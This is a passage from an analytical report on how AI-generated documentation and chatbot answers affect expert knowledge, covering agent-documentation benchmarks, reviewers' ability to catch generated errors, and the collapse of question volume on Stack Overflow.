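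How AI-generated documentation affects someone depends on their job. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that proofreading is a side task for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant. They expect AI coding tools to raise the pay of senior software engineers, who can concentrate on design, and to lower entry-level pay, because writing working code was junior engineers' most valuable skill. By the same reasoning, a senior engineer gains when AI writes the reference pages, but a technical writer hired to write them may lose.

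Wang supports the hopeful view with the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew 55% between 2016 and 2025. This growth shows continuing demand for radiologists, but it can't show that their expertise has become more valuable. Radiologists' pay would be better evidence, since the number of inventory clerks also grew while their pay fell.

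The hopeful view also depends on experts having new problems to move to. Autor and Thompson call it a fallacy to think there is only so much new expertise to master. About 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But they add that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose old skills lost value. Beginners also need somewhere to learn, since firms can't all hire people whom other firms have trained. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and similar schemes to provide that training.

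Human experts may not always have harder tasks to move to. For a short time, a person and a chess computer working together could beat either one alone, but eventually the person's help stopped improving the computer's play. The wage evidence also comes from an era when software followed rules that programmers had spelled out. AI can learn from examples what nobody has put into words, so it may be able to do a job's expert tasks sooner than older software could. Even where an expert's pay rises, that is no reason to publish, and an expert whose knowledge has become scarcer may have more to lose by giving it away.

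### Objections to the collapse model

One of Kallel and El Louadi's objections to the collapse model concerns its elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. They think it varies too widely for a single number to represent, because liability, licences and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning even when a machine answers well. Part of this objection is already met, because in the model more accurate advice shrinks the shared stock of knowledge even where the elasticity is too low for a collapse.

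Acemoglu and colleagues don't show how far it shrinks in any real profession, and the outcome depends heavily on the elasticity, meaning how strongly effort responds to reward. In the group of ten, with α at 2 and an AI precision of 8, the long-run chance of success was 0.39. If α is 5, a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by only about 3%. The same AI then reduces the stock from 6.1 to 4.0, but the chance of success settles at 0.95, compared with 0.79 without AI, even though people in this group still cut their effort by more than two-thirds. A profession like that would gain a great deal from nearly perfect advice.

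To find out where real professions stand, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that get AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count public contributions, because private output can rise while sharing falls. They would also distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, since Kallel and El Louadi expect the second group to matter more for collapse. Such a study would measure only the first few years' response, while the model's outcome depends on habits over decades.

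#### AI's own contributions

A further objection is that AI already produces general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures for biologists everywhere to use. The model's synthetic-data extension already allows for this, and AI needs to add very little general knowledge to keep success at its pre-AI level, even when its advice is nearly perfect. With α at 2 and an AI precision of 8, a contribution of about 0.09 per period is enough to keep success at 0.69. This contribution is less than a twentieth of what the ten people used to add.

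Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the stock of knowledge falls as the AI's advice improves and rises as the AI's own contribution to the stock grows. Their extension keeps that contribution fixed while the advice improves, whereas Kallel and El Louadi let it grow with the AI's accuracy. If a new model both gives better advice and contributes more, the result from Acemoglu and colleagues doesn't show which effect is larger.

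AI could also raise the public yield of human effort by making findings easier to write up. In the model, this has the same effect as enlarging the group, because only the product of group size and public yield matters. Suppose that only written-up findings reach other people, and that the share written up rises from half to five-sixths, as it did for the expert whose reward halved. At an AI precision of 4, success then settles at 0.75 instead of 0.68, which is better than the 0.69 without AI. At a precision of 8, it settles at only 0.45. Easier writing can make good AI advice a long-run gain, but a one-time improvement in writing can't keep offsetting the effect of advice that continues to improve. The extension in which AI enlarges the group's effective size leads to the same conclusion.

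#### Effort that moves to harder problems

Kallel and El Louadi think reallocated effort could refute the whole mechanism. Studies of customer-support staff and professional writers have found that AI helps them finish sooner. If people spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn, general knowledge could grow. But those studies measured output on the original tasks, so they don't show how people used the time they saved.

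The model comes closest to answering this objection in an extension that loosens the link between effort and public contribution. If a 10% cut in effort reduces the contribution by only about 5%, collapse is possible only when the elasticity exceeds 8, rather than 4. But people in that extension still choose only how hard to work on their own case and can't switch to a different problem. Acemoglu and colleagues leave different types of effort to future research. The objection therefore stands until somebody measures what people do with the time they save. One piece of evidence is whether public questions have become harder.

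The model also leaves out kinds of knowledge that AI might create. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that people may lose recall of facts and routine procedures while getting better at framing problems and judging what a machine produces. It is unclear whether those gains would make up for the losses, and a model with one measure of general knowledge can't be used to answer the question.

Kallel and El Louadi also recall earlier alarms about new technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics said similar things about the printing press and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi take this record as a reason to think a collapse is less likely now. They concede that those inventions stored or spread the results of reasoning, while agentic AI can do some of the reasoning itself, so the precedents are only a rough guide.

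#### Who passes knowledge on

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and learns only for private gain. Real communities include older experts whose main work is passing on what they know. Drawing on evolutionary anthropology, she compares these experts to women past childbearing age who are still productive and help younger generations survive. Such women make up about a third of adult women in every human population studied, including hunter-gatherers. The experts' reward comes from their apprentices and their reputation, so better machine advice for novices doesn't remove it.

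Robbins notes that the synthetic-data extension already contains the necessary mathematics. A steady contribution from elders has the same effect as one from machines, so the stock can no longer settle at zero. The 0.09 per period that rescued the group of ten is less than half of what one member used to add, so one person who kept contributing at half the old rate would be enough, even with an AI precision of 8.

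Robbins's argument is weakest in assuming that experts' contribution will stay steady. Today's senior practitioners gained their judgement by working through cases, many of them routine. If novices hand those cases to AI, fewer of them will have anything to pass on in thirty years, and that contribution will shrink as the present generation retires. Compulsory training, such as medicine's, would slow the decline, though estimating by how much would require a model with overlapping generations. Senior practitioners also need people to teach, and an apprentice who asks a chatbot first may never bring them the hard case.

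Robbins proposes jobs in medicine, law, engineering and education for people with decades of experience, who would check AI output over time and use the failures they find to improve standards, documentation and training data. These jobs would pay experts to maintain general knowledge, which nobody in the collapse model has a reason to do. The plan would still depend on someone giving beginners the cases they need to become the next checkers.

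## Can generated documentation replace an expert's?

Robbins's plan to pay experienced people to correct AI output assumes they will keep finding things to correct. A much older argument implies that they will, because no document can contain everything a program's builders understand about it.

### Naur's argument that no text is enough

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a programmer's real product is a theory, meaning an understanding of a problem and of how the program deals with it. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program corresponds to things in the outside world and why each part is the way it is, and can see where a new feature belongs. The code and its documents record only part of that understanding.

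Naur's main evidence is a story about two teams. The first had built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The second wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language, and had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and access to the first team for advice. Several of the second team's proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. The first team spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later maintained the compiler without that advice, and after about ten years their additions had made its original structure useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. He advised new teams to solve the problem afresh, because documents alone would not revive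 the program.

Experts wrote the documents in this story, so the story counts against human documentation as much as generated documentation. Since even an expert's page falls short of the expert, the useful comparison is between a generated page and the page an expert would have written.

The story is also about people redesigning a compiler. People who only used it needed to know what to type and what the error messages meant, which they could learn from a manual. Barn and Clark, responding to Naur, go further and argue that it must be possible to state a theory of a program independently of the program. If they are right, a document could hold much of the theory, though some would presumably remain tacit.

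Naur's view fits what programmers report about code they didn't write. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), all 33 programmers interviewed agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. But when they rated their understanding of the code they had just produced in the experiment, about half reported no difference between the two, and the average gap was small. These are self-ratings, and people may misjudge their own understanding.

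### How a model documents a program

Several systems now document a whole repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) compares some of them, including RepoAgent, DocAgent and the commercial service DeepWiki. The details differ, but the usual method has three steps:

1. Ordinary software splits the code into units, such as functions, and records which units call which others.
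2. A language model describes each unit. Its prompt contains the unit's code and some information about the units it calls, because a function often makes little sense without them.
3. The model combines these descriptions into pages about files and larger parts of the program, and finally into an overview.

Suppose a unit of code sends a payment request and, if it fails, waits two seconds and tries again, for at most three attempts in all. The model can describe this correctly because all of it is in the code. But the programmer chose three because the card company had told her on the phone that it blocks a card after four failures, and that reason isn't in the code.

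A model asked for the reason will probably give the one programmers usually have, such as coping with brief network faults without overloading the server. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier project that trained a model on code changes whose programmers had stated their reasons, then used it to write reasons for other changes from the code alone. Such a model learns which reasons usually go with which changes, so it makes the same kind of guess. In the payment example, the guess sounds sensible, but an engineer who believed it might raise the limit to five and get customers' cards blocked.

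### Notes for coding agents

Documentation for coding agents is easier to test than documentation for people because researchers can give an agent the same task with and without a document and check the result automatically.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, did this with the notes for agents that many projects now keep in files called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. They used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such notes. Four agents, running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tried each task without notes, with the developers' notes, and with notes that a model had generated from the code. The developers' notes raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and the generated notes lowered it by 2 points. The difference between the two kinds of notes was distinguishable from chance, though neither kind's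 effect was when compared with having no notes. On 300 further tasks from well-known projects, generated notes lowered the success rate by half a point. Generated notes also raised the cost of the work by 20% or more.

The agents followed the notes, so the result can't be explained by agents ignoring them. They used one tool 1.6 times per task when the notes mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the overviews in the notes didn't help agents find the right files any sooner. An agent can read the code itself, so a summary of it adds little. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting notes to instructions that an agent needs and can't already find in the project. Notes written by stronger models were no more useful to weaker models than the weaker models' own notes.

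*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Neither the developers' notes nor a mostly generated wiki measurably changed success rates. Agents that came close to solving a task mostly failed because of the engineering, not because they lacked facts about the project. With only 17 tasks, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. One useful note warned that a project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full suite less often and finished about a quarter sooner, though this comparison covered only five tasks.

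Instructions for a type of job give a very different result. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and office work, each with a folder of instructions that contributors took from public collections or their own experience. These expert-curated instructions raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, averaged over 18 combinations of model and software. The gain was 29 points in natural science and 12 in software engineering, where models presumably already know more of the procedures.

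Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own instructions before a fresh session attempted the task. Pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no instructions. For two of the agents, the fresh session never opened the instructions in most of the runs the researchers examined. In another case, the generated instructions stated that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres, which made the answer a thousand times too small. The expert's instructions warned against that assumption, but the researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens the example. The agents were told not to solve the task while writing, so they based their instructions on reading about the work rather than doing it.

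*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed that. In this system, an agent writes instructions, watches other agents use them, works out what went wrong and writes a new version, up to four times. A separate reviewer rejects versions that change nothing of substance or that agents never open. The team tested the resulting instructions in October 2026 on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. The numbers are pass rates in percent.

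| Field (number of tasks) | No instructions | Expert-curated | Machine-written and tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0 | 40.0 | 92.0 |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0 | 47.1 | 65.7 |
| Media (9) | 55.6 | 68.9 | 84.4 |
| Industrial systems (11) | 23.6 | 41.8 | 47.3 |
| Office work (14) | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0 | 67.1 | 57.1 |
| Finance (9) | 28.9 | 37.8 | 26.7 |
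| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4 | 68.6 | 51.4 |
| All (83) | 45.5 | 56.4 | 60.7 |

Instructions the agent wrote without this trial and error scored 42.9%, still lower than the score with no instructions. Most of the agent's advantage over the experts comes from mathematics, software and media, and the experts did much better in science, finance and cybersecurity. Some fields had very few tasks, so their scores are rough estimates.

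The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who did not watch agents fail at the tasks and then revise their instructions. The method also works only where a program can check the answer reliably. Still, the result qualifies Naur's argument. He may be right that understanding comes from doing the work, but here a machine did the work repeatedly and wrote down something useful.

These gains also depend on agents finding the right instructions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) had agents search a collection of 34,000 instruction sets. The benefit shrank, and nearly disappeared when the collection didn't include the expert-curated sets.

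### Documentation for people

Readers often rate generated text as highly as human text, at least for short comments. *LLMCup* (2025) tested a system that updates code comments after the code changes. Seven graduate students rated 100 pairs of comments, with one written by the system and one by the original developer in each pair, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, the system's comments scored 4.14 for consistency with the code and 4.42 for helpfulness, compared with 3.81 and 4.37 for the developers' comments. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), which covers 31 papers, also reports that generated documentation can match or beat human documentation. Most of these studies took place in laboratories, often with students.

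The developers had written their comments during ordinary work, so the students weren't comparing the system with an expert's best effort. The students could check a comment against the code, but they couldn't notice when the comment left out a reason that wasn't in the code.

Professional standards are harder to meet. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could update the public documentation of open-source products well enough for experienced technical writers to accept it. Each of the 292 cases gave an agent a project and either a change to its code or a reader's complaint. The agent had to decide whether the documentation needed changing and, if so, change it in one attempt. The result was scored against a detailed checklist. For a change that let users combine several groups of settings, for example, one item might require the documentation to explain that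 later settings override earlier ones. A serious defect, such as an invented command, capped the score at 60 out of 100.

The best of seven agents scored 47.3. Liu and colleagues warn against reading this as a percentage of an expert's ability, and no human writer took the test, so we don't know what an expert would have scored. Liu works for Promptless, a company that sells AI documentation tools. Only 6.1% of the agents' edits contained anything invented, but 36.6% had technical inaccuracies and 45.5% left readers unable to finish what they were trying to do. The agents often described a feature without checking how people use it, or filled a gap in the evidence with a plausible assumption.

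The agents also had no internet access and nobody to ask, while a technical writer can usually ask the engineer. The test predates the GPT-6 models, so current agents may do better.

### Ageing

In a survey reported in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 45.9% of the 157 developers who answered questions about documentation and related work wanted AI to keep documents up to date as the code changes. For text that comes entirely from the code, a model could rewrite the page after every change. In DoGBench, though, about 30% of the agents' edits fixed the first relevant page and left other affected pages out of date.

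AI tools have already presented outdated documentation as advice. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* linked a series of faults at Amazon's shopping site to AI tools. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki." Amazon attributes the incident to user error unrelated to AI. Even on Amazon's account, the engineer received outdated information as advice on the problem at hand, which is more persuasive than a wiki page that looks old.

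The second case is an anecdote from an unnamed company, so it is weaker evidence. In The Content Wrangler's *AI Didn't Create Documentation Debt — It Exposed It*, a client describes an AI tool that guides engineers through security breaches. It told them to isolate a compromised server with a setting that the company had discontinued months earlier, because a public guide still listed it. It also told a customer to turn an abandoned encryption option back on. The reasons for abandoning the option were in a chat between two engineers who had since left. A reviewer used to catch such problems, but she had retired and nobody had taken over her role.

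Incorrect documentation may be worse for AI readers than no documentation. *Reversa* (2026) cites a study by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so. Deleting old pages might therefore help more than generating new ones.

### What checking costs

Checking a generated page takes time and doesn't prevent all the damage from its errors, because people are poor at spotting plausible mistakes.

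In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions, each with a generated assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. One function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. Its assertion skipped every pair of equal values, when it should only have avoided comparing a number with itself. It would therefore ignore two fives in a list, although no two numbers can be closer.

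The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases. Some assertions came with a generated explanation in plain English, but overall the explanations didn't help. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and they made people more confident than they were with no explanation. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which make more mistakes than current models, but the finding is about how well programmers spot mistakes.

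Suppose reviewers did equally well on a page of documentation with 20 statements, two of them wrong. They would catch one of the errors and approve the other, feeling fairly sure of their judgment. They would also object to about five of the 18 correct statements and spend time investigating them. An engineer who built the product would probably do better, but the generated page was supposed to save her time.

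Agents also add to the work of checking by making unnecessary edits. In DoGBench, the agent running on GPT-5.5 edited the documentation in 25 of the 35 cases that required no change. Someone has to review each of those edits, and any that get through give readers more to search and maintainers more to keep up to date.

Some projects apparently skip much of the checking. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) examined 1,997 proposed changes to software documentation and found that agents submitted many more than people. People usually made few edits to what the agents wrote. The text may have been good, but the experiment with assertions suggests that reviewers would often let it through even if it wasn't.

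### How close each kind of text is

How far a model can replace an expert depends mainly on whether the material it has contains the necessary facts and on how easily someone can check the result.

| Kind of text | Where the facts are | How far generated text can replace an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for one function | In the code | Almost completely |
| Reference for a whole product | In the code, but spread across many files | Partly; DoGBench found frequent inaccuracies and gaps |
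| Instructions that a program can test | In trial runs | Overall yes, though experts led in some fields |
| Other instructions | Partly in readers' experience | Partly; readers often couldn't finish the task |
| Rationale | In messages and discussions, if anyone wrote them down | Only for reasons already on record |
| Explanation for one person | In the question, the training data and any documents the model looks up | Well for common problems, badly where local facts are missing or out of date |

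Models may explain the reasons behind design decisions less well than their scores suggest. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026), four models recovered design decisions from records of code changes "to a moderate extent," though they scored above 0.81 out of 1. The measure compares the meaning of the model's words with the meaning of a reference answer, so a decision described in the right vocabulary but with the wrong reason can still score well. A developer in the survey about documentation said that AI models aren't smart enough yet to explain the "whys" completely.

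In an earlier round of SkillsBench, reported in *SoK* (2026), agents scored 1.3 points lower with instructions they had written themselves than with none. The gap was 8 to 12 points in the later round and 2.6 points in the October test with GPT-6 Luna. The models and methods differed, so these figures don't form a trend, but they show no sign that newer models write better instructions just by thinking about a task. Machine-written instructions overtook the experts' overall only once agents could test and revise them, and that took less than a year. Optimising one set used about 8.7 million input tokens (word fragments) but none of an expert's time.

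In fields where testing worked, an expert may soon be more useful for designing the test than for writing the instructions. It would be much harder to test a hospital's guide to breaking bad news this way, or an explanation of why a team rejected a design five years ago.

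## Do experts share less in public once machines answer?

A model can pass on an expert's reasons only if the expert put them somewhere the model can access them. For programming, the best-studied such place is Stack Overflow, where anyone can post or answer a question. Readers vote on questions and answers, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Each exchange stays online for people who later have the same problem, but users have now almost stopped posting new questions.

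### How far the questions have fallen

Users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. Both figures appear in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) and come from the site's public database, as do these totals:

| Period | Questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | 156,000 |
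| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

The number of questions on Stack Overflow began to decline before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but accounts differ on when. The blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, which uses a programmer's count of all 216 months, dates the start of the sustained fall to March 2018, when questions were 14% down on a year earlier. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) dates the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions more aggressively. The yearly totals fit the 2018 date better, since they stayed above two million until 2017, and March 2014 was one high month in a long plateau.

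The yearly total fell faster after 2022. It dropped 39% over the six years from 2016 to 2022, then 41% in 2023 alone, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

### Why the published figures disagree

News reports give different figures for the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow in December 2025. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862, Futurism's *Stack Underflow* gives 3,607, and PPC Land's series gives 3,314. Deletions probably explain the difference. The usual query counts only the questions still on the site when somebody runs it, so a month's figure shrinks as moderators and users remove questions.

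The highest figure, 6,866, comes from Oh's Sherwood News article *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI*. In a post with the same title, the blogger jpluimers (2026) examined the chart behind the figure, found the words "including deleted questions" on its axis, and published a query that produces a very similar graph.

Slashdot's figure of "about 300" questions a month, published on 5 January 2026, is a different kind of mistake, because it almost certainly covers only the first days of that month. January's total was 2,910 questions, or 94 a day, so three days would give about 280.

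The December 2025 figures cast doubt on PPC Land's argument that the true fall since 2014 is even steeper than 99.3% because people have had longer to delete old questions. By Techzine's count, 44% of that month's questions had already gone, and by August 2026 a little over half had, so most deletion seems to happen within weeks. If moderators deleted a smaller share in 2014 than they do now, the true fall is slightly less steep. The difference hardly matters, because the 6,866 questions of December 2025 would still be a 97% fall even if none from March 2014 had been deleted.

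Counts for the latest month, July 2026, also differ. The blogger who counted all 216 months got 1,346 questions, or 43 a day, while PPC Land's figure is 1,442. July was up from 1,076 in June, but one month's rise isn't enough to show that the decline has stopped.

### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

Stack Overflow was already shrinking, so it would have lost some questions even without ChatGPT. To separate ChatGPT's effect from the existing decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT. Two were programming sites, one in Russian and one in Chinese, serving countries where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. The other two covered university-level and research-level mathematics, which ChatGPT was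 bad at when it came out.

The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in posts on Stack Overflow and removes the change on the other sites over the same weeks. The weekly total of questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell by a third in six months, from about 60,000 to about 40,000. If the other sites had lost a ninth of their posts in that time, we would expect Stack Overflow to have kept eight-ninths of its own. It kept two-thirds, so the relative fall would be a quarter.

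"Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms" estimates that activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, and 15% on average over the whole period, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites and mathematics forums. It treats the estimate as a lower bound because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway and some mathematicians must have tried it. The method assumes that activity on the sites would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it roughly had before the release.

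They also checked whether ChatGPT had only reduced poor questions from beginners. Posts got about the same votes as before, and posting fell by similar amounts among new users and those with more than 100 earlier posts. They call the second group experts, although the label is based on how active people were, not how much they knew. Posting fell more for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training text.

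Their data stop in May 2023, when Stack Overflow was still getting far more questions in a month than it got in the first seven months of 2026. For later years, researchers have mostly extended the earlier trend and compared it with the actual number of questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 programming languages in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* and found about 80% fewer questions by November 2025 than the trend predicted. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because the study uses no comparison sites and so attributes to AI any drop caused by Stack Overflow's other problems over those three years.

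### A harder mix of fewer questions

One hopeful view is that experts freed from routine questions will turn to harder ones, so public discussion could become more valuable even as it shrinks. Similarly, Oh quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, as saying that nearly all of the decline in early 2023 was in very simple questions, and that people still bring complex ones to the site "because there's no other place."

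*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) starts from the same hypothesis, that programmers take elementary problems to ChatGPT and still need other people for advanced ones. It uses about six million posts from the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release and from the same months a year earlier, to avoid mistaking seasonal changes for effects of ChatGPT. Six months is too short to show where the mix of questions would end up, but Han and colleagues followed it for three years.

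A language model labeled 54,600 Python questions, 30 from each day, as basic, intermediate or advanced. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Nearly all the lost share was in subjects that people had already discussed at length, where a chatbot has plenty of material to draw on. Subjects with little earlier discussion gained share. For example, the share of the tag for programming with OpenAI's service grew nineteenfold, though only to 0.15%.

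But the number of advanced questions fell by 86% even as their share more than tripled. Early in 2023 the site received about 100,000 questions a month, and 15% of them, about 15,000, were advanced. In December 2025 it received about 4,000, and 53.8% of them, about 2,150, were advanced.

This calculation is rough because it applies percentages for Python to the whole site, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Even if all 6,866 questions posted in December 2025, including those since deleted, had been advanced, they would have been fewer than half as many as the 15,000 of early 2023. By July 2026 the whole site was receiving only about a tenth of that number.

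Chatbots didn't cause all of this fall, because questions were already declining and some of the lost questions would have been advanced ones. In November 2025, the number of questions was a fifth of what the earlier trend predicted. Advanced questions made up 3.6 times their earlier share of 15%, so if that share would otherwise have stayed the same, there were about 28% fewer of them than the trend would have produced. That estimate may well be too low, because Han and colleagues started their trend in late 2020, after the pandemic had pushed questions up. Their trend therefore falls steeply, which leaves less of the decline to attribute to AI. The 86% fall is the better guide to how much hard material still reaches the public record, whatever the cause.

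It is also unclear how much harder the questions are. The researchers checked the model that labels the questions against four human labellers, but only on the 124 of 324 questions where all four agreed, which were presumably the clearest cases. A second measure, the number of branches and loops in the code people paste into their questions, was only about 5% above its earlier trend after three years across 13 languages. Some askers may also now polish their questions with a chatbot, which could make an ordinary problem look advanced to the model.

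Chandrasekar's claim that complex questions still come to the site therefore holds for their share of all questions, but not for their number. A site may also be unable to survive on hard questions alone. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, the researcher Sharma points out that routine questions bring in the traffic. An expert who visits to answer easy questions may notice a hard one, and without the easy ones she has less reason to visit.

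### Who still answers

Questions mostly come from people who lack knowledge, so counting them only indirectly measures whether experts share less. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, also looked at answers. Among users who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release, they defined habitual askers as those whose posts were at least 80% questions, and habitual answerers as those whose posts were at least 80% answers. These groups made up only 1.2% and 2.2% of users, because 95% of users had posted fewer than ten times. Kim and colleagues then compared that year with the year after the release.

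Habitual answerers each posted about 3.8 answers a week at the start of the study. That average dropped by about 0.2 when ChatGPT came out and then declined faster than before. The share of their answers that askers accepted rose by about 2 percentage points at first, then fell slightly.

Habitual askers appear to have done the reverse. They asked fewer questions and, on average, posted more answers, but the share of those answers that questioners accepted fell by 2 points and kept falling. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI helped people contribute who had wanted to but lacked the knowledge or confidence. As evidence, they compared people's answers to 54,575 of the site's questions with GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions. After the release, the habitual askers' answers became more like GPT-3.5's, while the habitual answerers' barely changed.

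But the average rose because many people who had answered little stopped answering. Of about 11,300 habitual askers, some 7,300 answered at least one question in the year before ChatGPT, and only 3,400 did in the year after. Those who stopped had averaged 1.8 answers each, while those who continued wrote about as many as before (2.75 each, against 2.77). The 3,400 include 611 people who hadn't answered before and now averaged 2.4 answers. If these averages cover a full year, the group's total fell from about 16,000 answers to about 9,100. Habitual askers, like the other group, therefore contributed less, and the finding that they "shifted" to answering holds only for the average among those who still answered.

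Kim and colleagues also report that habitual answerers ask more about new subjects than others do. After ChatGPT's release, 3.3% of their questions had a tag that hadn't existed before it, compared with 1.9% for habitual askers. This shows a difference between the groups but not a change over time, since nobody could have used those tags before the release.

The figures don't show why answerers wrote less. Answerers may have lost interest, or they may have been just as willing but found fewer questions to answer. A shortage of questions would be enough to reduce the public record, but a site could fix it by finding better questions. Lost interest would be harder to reverse. The higher acceptance rate is some evidence that the answers people did write were at least as useful as before, though only the asker decides which answer to accept.

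Stack Overflow is also a poor place to look for the benefits that the hopeful view predicts, because it banned AI-generated content five days after ChatGPT appeared. An expert who has a model turn her rough notes into an answer breaks the rules if she posts it there. If easier writing has led experts to publish more, the extra pages would be on blogs, in code repositories and on company documentation sites, and a count of Stack Overflow posts would not include them.

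### Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion boards, had no decline comparable to Stack Overflow's, according to an early study by Burtch and colleagues. Han and colleagues take this to mean that chatbots displace the production of knowledge but not online participation in general. People go to Reddit partly for company and opinions, which they may not want from a machine.

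The number of posts could stay steady while experts contribute less, if newcomers post more. Studies summarised by Kim and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, newcomers posted more on Reddit's factual boards, where AI could help them write, while expert users became less active on some boards with many loyal members. Chatbots make it easier to produce a plausible post, so the number of posts is becoming a worse measure of how much knowledge people share.

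Lyu and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles that closely resemble what ChatGPT writes on the same subject with articles that don't. Kim and colleagues report that page views and editing both declined more for the similar articles. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia doesn't easily explain this difference, because it would have affected both kinds. The difference fits substitution, since readers are most likely to skip a page when a chatbot can give them the same content.

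The most recent traffic figure, which covers only reading, is from Wikipedia. Human visits fell 8% in a year, according to PPC Land, while total visits rose because automated visits increased by more than human visits fell. The fall in human visits is much smaller than Stack Overflow's decline, perhaps because people can use an encyclopedia without writing anything, or because many still want a page they can check. But fewer readers probably means fewer future editors, since people generally start editing after noticing a mistake or a gap while reading.

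Search engines reduced people's need to visit the sources of information before chatbots did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a "paradox of re-use", in which Google shows facts from Wikipedia beside its search results, making Wikipedia more useful while fewer people need to visit it.

AI may also help established editors more than new ones. Kim and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced Wikipedia editors said they used AI to work on subjects new to them, while newcomers had AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the site's guidelines. Stack Overflow showed a similar split between habitual askers and habitual answerers, with the askers' answers accepted less often.

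### Other explanations for the fall

#### Strict moderation

Many programmers blame Stack Overflow for its decline. Its founders wanted each question to work like an encyclopedia entry that would still help people in ten years, so moderators closed duplicates and questions they thought poor. A newcomer could have a question closed within minutes, with a link to an eight-year-old thread about something slightly different. One study of 968 posts by new users found that 49% ran into obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. In 2018 one of the company's vice presidents wrote that too many people found the site "hostile or elitist". Moderation frustrated experts too, and a commenter on Slashdot describes giving up after moderators repeatedly deleted detailed answers over tags and formatting.

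This is a good explanation for the slow decline. It explains the steep one much less well, because the rules didn't suddenly change in November 2022. Three of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' four comparison sites are in the same network as Stack Overflow, with similar voting and moderation, and activity on them didn't fall nearly as fast. The moderators' strike can't explain the early drop either, because it began in June 2023 and the six-month comparison had ended in May. The moderators walked out after the company told them to stop flagging AI-generated content, and the strike may well have made the later decline worse.

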